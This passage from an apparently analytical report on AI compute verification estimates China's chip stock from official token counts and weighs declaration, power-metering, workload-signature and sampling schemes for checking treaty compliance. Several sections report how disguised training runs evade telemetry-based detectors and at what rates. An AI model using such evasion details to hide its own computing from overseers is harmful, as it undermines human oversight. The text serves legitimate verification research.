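China's industry ministry publishes a total for the country's AI computing capacity that resembles a declaration. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026), a Korean-language article from the Chinese state news agency, gives the ministry's total for the end of June 2026 as 2,185 exaFLOPS, or about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, up 177% in a year.

The ministry's total is about 2.2 million H100e if it counts 16-bit operations and about 1.1 million if it counts 8-bit operations, based on the H100's peak speed at each precision. Koopmanschap and Barten use an older count that attributes 1.12 million to China. The official total has grown quickly since that count, which favours the 16-bit reading.

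The two counts may also cover different chips. Epoch AI's figure for China includes Huawei's chips and the Nvidia and AMD chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels. Epoch AI lists smuggled chips separately and leaves out computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. A ministry that adds up data centre capacity could easily include smuggled chips without identifying them.

### China's tokens

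For the usage side of the budget, Chinese officials publish daily token counts. Zhu, in *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months*, reports figures from the head of the National Data Administration, the government's data regulator. Daily use rose from 100 billion tokens at the start of 2024 to 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion in March 2026. TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports that it had passed 500 trillion by June. *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, gives the same figure from a state research institute's report and says it was nearly four times the December 2025 level.

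These figures go out of date quickly. Xinhua's article still gave 140 trillion tokens a day in August, and an outsider who relied on it would have underestimated June's usage by a factor of 3.6. At June's rate, China would process about 45 quadrillion tokens a quarter, more than the 40 quadrillion that Exponential View had estimated for the whole world only months earlier.

The counts also depend on what officials include. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) gives the official total for 2025 as 21.1 quadrillion tokens. 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026), from a Chinese financial newspaper, reports that models on China's public clouds processed only 1.94 quadrillion that year, about an eleventh as many. The cloud figure presumably leaves out what companies process for their own apps. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud division, had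 49.5% of the market for models on public clouds.

Even the official figures are hard to reconcile. Daily use rose from a little over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end. Linear growth would have produced a total of about 18 quadrillion for the year, and exponential growth much less. The reported total of 21.1 quadrillion is possible only if most of the growth came early in the year or the total was counted differently from daily use.

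The best company figure is for ByteDance. The same newspaper article reports that the company's Doubao models were processing 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, more than ten times as many as a year earlier. That is over a third of the national total. It works out to about 2.1 billion tokens per second, compared with Google's 1.2 billion in May.

### From tokens to chips

Five hundred trillion tokens a day is 5.8 billion per second. The first three rows of this table use Epoch AI's speeds for a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6, as in the estimate for Google. The last row scales up from a day in early 2025 when DeepSeek processed 776 billion tokens, including cached ones, on 1,814 chips.

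| Basis | H100e needed | Share of 2.2 million | Share of 1.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts of 8,000 tokens | 290,000 | 13% | 27% |
| Prompts of 25,000 tokens | 340,000 | 15% | 31% |
| Prompts of 128,000 tokens | 820,000 | 37% | 74% |
| DeepSeek's day | 1,170,000 | 53% | 106% |

The estimates differ by a factor of four, and the two readings of the official stock differ by a factor of two. Depending on the combination, inference takes anywhere from an eighth of China's chips to slightly more than all of them. The table assumes a fairly large model, but many Chinese tokens probably come from smaller ones, which would lower the figure in every row. Caching also lowers the first three rows, which treat every prompt as new text. Two other factors raise the figures: China's fleet includes many chips that are older or less efficient than the GB200, and live services run more slowly than Epoch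 AI's formulas assume.

Research and training must be added to this. If they take as much computing as inference, as they did at OpenAI in 2025, the last row rises to 2.3 million H100e, which exceeds the official stock on either reading, by between 130,000 and 1.2 million H100e. Xinhua also reports that China's computing facilities were 71.4% in use. If that means they were idle the rest of the time, the apparent deficit grows by several hundred thousand H100e. But the deficit depends on serving speeds from early 2025, and better software since then could easily remove it. With Epoch AI's speeds for short prompts, inference and research together need only 590,000 H100e, and the budget shows a large surplus.

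Comparing growth rates avoids some of these problems because errors that stay the same between periods cancel out. Between December 2025 and June 2026, China's tokens grew almost fourfold. The official stock, growing 177% a year, would have increased about 1.7-fold over those six months. Each unit of capacity used for inference therefore had to process about 2.4 times as many tokens in June as in December, unless companies moved chips to inference from other work. If inference already used more than about 42% of the stock in December, moving all the other declared chips to it would not have covered the growth without more tokens per chip.

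More efficient models and chips could explain a gain of that size, and so could a shift towards agents, whose prompts are mostly cached text. The state research institute found that the average price of Chinese model services had nearly doubled since the second half of 2025, after two years of price cuts, which suggests that capacity was also tight. A chip shortage would explain the price rise, but the number of chips can't be estimated from prices alone.

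Work done abroad further complicates the comparison. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance. Those chips equal roughly 91,000 H100e, and processing all of Doubao's 180 trillion daily tokens would take about 105,000 at Epoch AI's speeds for short prompts. If officials count tokens by company but chips by location, they would count a large share of the tokens without the chips that processed them.

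Beijing's new "token factories", data centres that sell tokens instead of renting out chips, could provide a better rate for converting tokens into chips. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reports that the first one can process up to 1.4 trillion tokens a day, so China's use in June equals the full output of about 360 such sites. Epoch AI's short-prompt speeds imply that the site needs about 800 H100e, while DeepSeek's figures for one day imply about 3,300. The site's actual chip count would show which estimate is closer. The city also plans to rate these sites on throughput and on the share of tokens that come from the cache, two of the numbers outsiders most need.

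The national budget still sets a higher floor than a single training run. Unemployment Labs estimates that Kimi K3, one of China's largest recent models, took 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells to train, so a single-run test would accept a declaration as low as about 7,600 H100e for the whole country. The smallest plausible figure for inference and research is 590,000 H100e, almost 80 times as many. But China could declare 590,000 and still leave out between 500,000 and 1.6 million H100e of its published stock. At 35% utilisation, even 500,000 undeclared H100e could do about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a quarter, 37 times the compute used in the final training run of Llama 3.1 405B.

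## Replacing outside estimates with declarations and measurements

Most of the error in an outside budget comes from estimating inference and research compute, and the developer already knows both figures. Companies that rent out chips bill by the hour, so they record who used the chips and for how long. A developer that runs its own data centres needs similar records to plan its work. A treaty or a regulator could require a summary of those records along with the chip count.

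### What a party could declare

| Line of the budget | What the party would declare | What outsiders use now | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer inference | Chip-hours and tokens for each model, with fresh input, cached input and output listed separately | Token totals, or revenue and a guessed margin | The cost of serving each model, and so the profit on it |
| Final training runs | Every run above a set size, released or not, with dates, chip-hours and FLOP | Released models and rules of thumb | Models the company has not announced |
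| Research computing | Chip-hours for experiments, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and staff use | Ratios from three companies | Which ideas the company is betting on |
| Idle time | Chip-hours without a job, and the reason | A guess, such as 8% | How reliable its sites are and how much spare capacity it has |

Accurate figures would make the budget far more precise. For the invented developer with 30,000 chips' worth of unexplained work, the outsider's total had a standard deviation of about 28,000 chips. Knowing each budget line to within 5% would reduce that to about 2,000, and the excess would be obvious.

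Developers would object most to declaring how much computing they use for research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats the division of computing between projects as private information, alongside training code. Token counts for each model are also sensitive when declared with chip-hours, because together they show what a token costs to produce. Google already publishes a token total without chip-hours, which reveals much less. Idle time is probably the easiest category to declare.

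Regulators can already get some of this information. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the FLOP, training time and known or estimated energy use of each model, and to provide these details on request. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use the energy figure to estimate the training compute itself. But these rules cover the training of particular models, so the information would fill in only one row of the table.

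Coarse declarations would protect most of the secrets. The budget needs only the total of all research computing, and a competitor could learn little about individual projects from one number a quarter. Where a verifier needs more detail, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a way to check a detailed declaration without the verifier seeing its contents. The developer loads the declaration onto a computer in a room that both sides supervise, and employees read the parts that concern their own work and can report anything false. The verifier takes away only a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and uses it to confirm that the developer made the same declaration elsewhere.

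A party can overstate or disguise the work it declares, so a declaration is worth little until someone can check it.

### Compute accounting

In compute accounting, a verifier measures how much computing the declared chips did, then checks whether the declared work explains nearly all of it. If it does, those chips could not also have run a large undeclared job.

This addresses the surplus side of the fleet budget. It can't find chips at an undeclared site, but it makes them harder to use. Once a verifier has confirmed how many tokens the declared chips produced, evidence that customers received far more would point to undeclared chips.

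Chips suit compute accounting better than the other resources AI developers need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* compares these resources by how specialised and how physically large they are. Datasets and algorithms have almost no physical presence. Researchers are easier to find, but they don't spend all their time on AI. Water has many other uses, and some data centres need little of it. Electricity comes closest to chips, since large AI data centres often have their own substations, but power lines also serve other users. High-end AI chips are both specialised and bulky, so a verifier can track them without looking into much unrelated activity.

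No simple instrument shows how much arithmetic a chip has done. Utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. A job of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy about 144 H100s for a quarter at 90% utilisation and about 13,000 at 1%. A verifier who knows that 13,000 chips were switched on, and that the party ran a job of that size, still can't tell whether the job used all of them or only about 144.

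*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three ways around this problem. All three depend on first confirming the declared work, for example by re-running parts of it.

### Option A: assume the work ran efficiently

In the simplest version, the verifier counts active chip-hours, perhaps with sealed electricity meters on each server, and compares them with this figure:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

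The verifier assumes a high utilisation so that an efficient party has no spare chip-hours, but this can make honest parties with lower utilisation look suspicious. DeepSeek-V3's training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.788 million chip-hours. If the verifier assumed 50% utilisation, the declared operations would account for only 1.85 million of those chip-hours. The other 0.93 million could have done another 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the same utilisation, which is above the limit on training runs in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. DeepSeek would have come under suspicion even though its chips were busier than most. Under the same assumption, a developer that trained at 15% utilisation, the bottom of the range that Denain and Wu assumed, could account for only 30% of its chip-hours.

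The same assumption would fit inference even less well. DeepSeek's chips ran at about 20% of peak while serving customers on the day for which it published figures, so the assumption would explain about 18,000 of the 43,500 chip-hours used. A verifier would need separate figures for training and inference, and probably for each type of chip and model. Calculating these from the chip and model designs could be more precise than using developers' best results.

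*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that helping an inefficient party reach the assumed figure would mean giving it technical knowledge, which is awkward between rivals. Even the chip's peak speed may need checking, since the manufacturer could be in the same country as the party and willing to understate that speed.

### Option B: estimate the operations from power use

The second approach measures the arithmetic more directly, through electricity:

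operations performed = power × operations per joule × time

A slow chip is less of a problem when the verifier estimates operations from power. A processor that spends most of its time waiting for memory does fewer operations, and a good estimate would reflect that, so the verifier doesn't need to guess how efficient the party is.

It does need to allow for arithmetic that chips do more than once. During training, it is often quicker to recalculate an intermediate result than to fetch it from memory. The utilisation figure used so far, MFU, leaves out this repeated work, while a second measure, hardware utilisation or HFU, includes it. The declared work then explains this much:

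operations accounted for = declared operations × (HFU ÷ MFU)

The cautious choice is to assume a low ratio of operations performed to operations declared. The strictest ratio is 1, which allows no recalculation. If a run performs 1.25 operations for every one declared, a ratio of 1 leaves a fifth of the measured total unexplained. An agreement could forbid parties to exceed the assumed ratio, but banning recalculation would slow training considerably. A ban suits inference better, because inference normally involves no recalculation.

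The number of operations per joule is harder to establish because it depends on the number format, memory traffic, clock speed and temperature. When Meta trained Llama 3, its throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. A power reading might therefore give only a list of possible totals, with one for training and another for running a model, and the party would have to show the results of one of those workloads.

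A few standard power meters can cover a whole data centre, but the verifier must then subtract the power used by cooling, networks and ordinary processors. Measuring each chip separately avoids this subtraction but requires thousands of devices, some of them inside the servers.

### Option C: match each job's signature

Training and inference draw power in different patterns, and they move data differently. The third option uses these patterns to check what each chip was doing:

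chip-hours accounted for = chip-hours whose physical signature matches confirmed, declared work

The verifier learns what pattern a job should produce by running it on similar hardware that the verifier controls, or by working out the pattern from the job's design. This requires no utilisation figure, because even an inefficient job has a pattern, and all the hours that match it count. Option C can also support option A, because a party that found a way to beat the assumed utilisation would probably produce an unfamiliar pattern.

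Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a version of this idea on 23.4 hours of current readings from a GPU, taken with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and senses the current in it. Kimpson's software learned only what idle time and inference looked like, then flagged anything else. It caught at least 99.9% of the recorded training segments, including training disguised in five ways.

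The test also showed why the line for idle time matters. When Kimpson left idle chips out of the permitted examples, the software raised an alarm for 99.97% of the declared idle time. A party that submitted an incomplete record would quickly find out, because the software would raise alarms almost constantly.

### What cloud providers can already tell

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so their suppliers' records could replace much of the guesswork about the two companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) made an early proposal for using those records. Billing data show which type of chip a customer had, how many, and for how many hours, and are hard for the customer to alter. Many providers also track power use and traffic between servers, and some track how busy each chip is. Providers generally can't see the customer's code or data.

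These measurements are enough to estimate what type of work a large job is doing. A big training run uses many thousands of linked chips, keeps them at a fairly constant load and exchanges little data with the internet. Under the proposal, customers would declare what they were using the chips for, software would compare the declarations with the measurements, and staff would follow up doubtful cases.

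Size is harder to establish, because the capacity a customer rents only sets an upper bound on it. Counters on the chips give a closer figure, but it is also an upper bound, since some of the operations they record may belong to other work.

In 2024 the best evidence on telling computing jobs apart came from small research datasets. Heim and colleagues cite software that reached 95% accuracy across ten kinds of AI model, but warn that real data centres are much more varied than these datasets and that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

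Accuracy has since improved, and researchers have begun testing against operators who try to hide their training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Over 1,404 test runs on nine types of GPU, the software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. Against the hardest disguises, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. The method also depends on the operator being unable to tamper with the readings, and preventing tampering would require protection built into the hardware.

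A sensor outside the chip avoids that assumption. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a current probe on the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. They also tested four ways of disguising training. Their software detected three of them at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, which rose to at least 98% with an extra rule. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a party that used them would need more chips for the same run. All the measurements came from one chip, and a real deployment would need inspectors' equipment on site.

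A third line of work concerns chips whose own readings nobody can trust. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) measured how long GPUs take to respond to computing and memory tasks, and found that the delays can reveal patterns of use. These delays could help test a claim that chips were idle.

If 70,000 chips were running inference, a false-alarm rate of 3% would mean that one round of checks wrongly flagged about 2,100 of them. That is more than five times the 370 chips that are enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a quarter. Repeating the checks would clear most of the wrongly flagged chips, unless the software kept misclassifying the same kind of job.

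Each cloud provider's records cover only the chips it rents out, and records from a company that is both cloud provider and developer, as Google is, are not independent evidence. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so Erben and colleagues suggest that the EU could start with a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud providers to confirm the developers' reports.

Billing records are available today, but the strongest measurements are years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by readiness and finds that those most needed to verify a treaty are the least mature. Counters built into chips to track FLOP for regulators would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

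### The case against totals

Totals might be the wrong thing to check, even if they are accurate. Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that figures such as total training FLOP or the split between training and inference are not enough to guard against covert development or use of AI.

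Governments could agree to run only models that have passed certain tests, or ban the use of AI for fraud and covert influence campaigns. A data centre that runs an approved model for a banned purpose could use the same number of chips, draw the same power and produce the same number of tokens as one that obeys the rules, so its compute budget could still balance.

Cankaya proposes checking individual jobs instead. Devices on the data centre's network links would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator kept the data. The verifier would later pick records at random, and the operator would have to produce data that matched the hashes. Isolated computers inside the data centre would re-run the sampled job, check that it gave the recorded output and screen it for banned uses. Each side would supply computers it trusted, and the verifier would normally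 learn only that the sample had passed.

The appeal of this method is its statistics. If a share *p* of the records is false, and a check always recognises a false record, the chance of finding at least one in *n* random checks is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 300 checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the records are false. With 3,000 checks, the limit falls to 0.1%. Fleet size does not change these numbers. The outside budget for the invented developer, by comparison, had an error of about 20%.

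However, a treaty that limits training runs to a fixed size needs more checks as the fleet grows, because the same run becomes a smaller share of the total. Suppose each check examines one chip-hour chosen at random, and a party uses 370 chips for a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Chips the verifier samples from | Share used for the forbidden run | Checks for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
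| 10,000 | 3.7% | 80 |
| 100,000 | 0.37% | 810 |
| 1,740,000 (OpenAI at the end of 2025, in H100e) | 0.02% | 14,000 |

Re-running 14,000 samples is feasible if each one is short. But nobody has built the whole system, and it would need guards, inspections and shielding to stop data from leaving by another route. It also suits inference better than training, because a training run may spread over an entire cluster whose internal traffic is very expensive to record. A record may fail the check because of cheating or a software fault, so the two sides would need an agreed way to tell which. Like compute accounting, sampling covers only the sites that inspectors know about.

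### What totals are good for

Whether totals are enough depends on the rule. For a cap on the number of chips a country may own, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that verifiers don't need to know what the chips are doing, only that there are no undeclared ones. For a limit on training, they need to know how much computing went to development and how much to everything else, but not what customers asked the models to do. The objection is strongest for rules about how people use a model, which a fleet budget cannot verify.

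To support limits on training, data centres could physically prevent some chips from joining large training runs. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links to each other but very slow links to anything outside. The outside links could carry text to and from users but would be too slow for the data that chips exchange in a large training run. The verifier could then count those chips as inference without classifying their work or seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

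Totals are also easy to collect. Cloud companies already hold the billing records, and a few meters can measure a data centre's power. Rivals might agree to exchange these totals years before they would let each other install devices on their networks.

They can also help a verifier decide where to check. Suppose a party has 100,000 chips at ten sites of equal size, and the declared work explains the chip-hours at nine of them but not at the tenth. If the forbidden run is at the tenth site, a verifier who samples only there needs about 80 checks instead of 810. Some checks should continue at the other sites, because the totals there may match only because the declarations are false.

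A mismatch in the totals would then only start an inquiry. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a verifier could first ask for clarification, then sample more heavily at the site in question, then inspect it more intrusively, and in extreme cases demand that some of the chips be switched off until the matter is settled.

Cankaya's own design also uses totals. The sampled records show how much memory and arithmetic the declared jobs should have needed, and a verifier can compare that with the tokens the chips produced. This check is a fleet budget for a few racks of chips, based on measurements instead of estimates.
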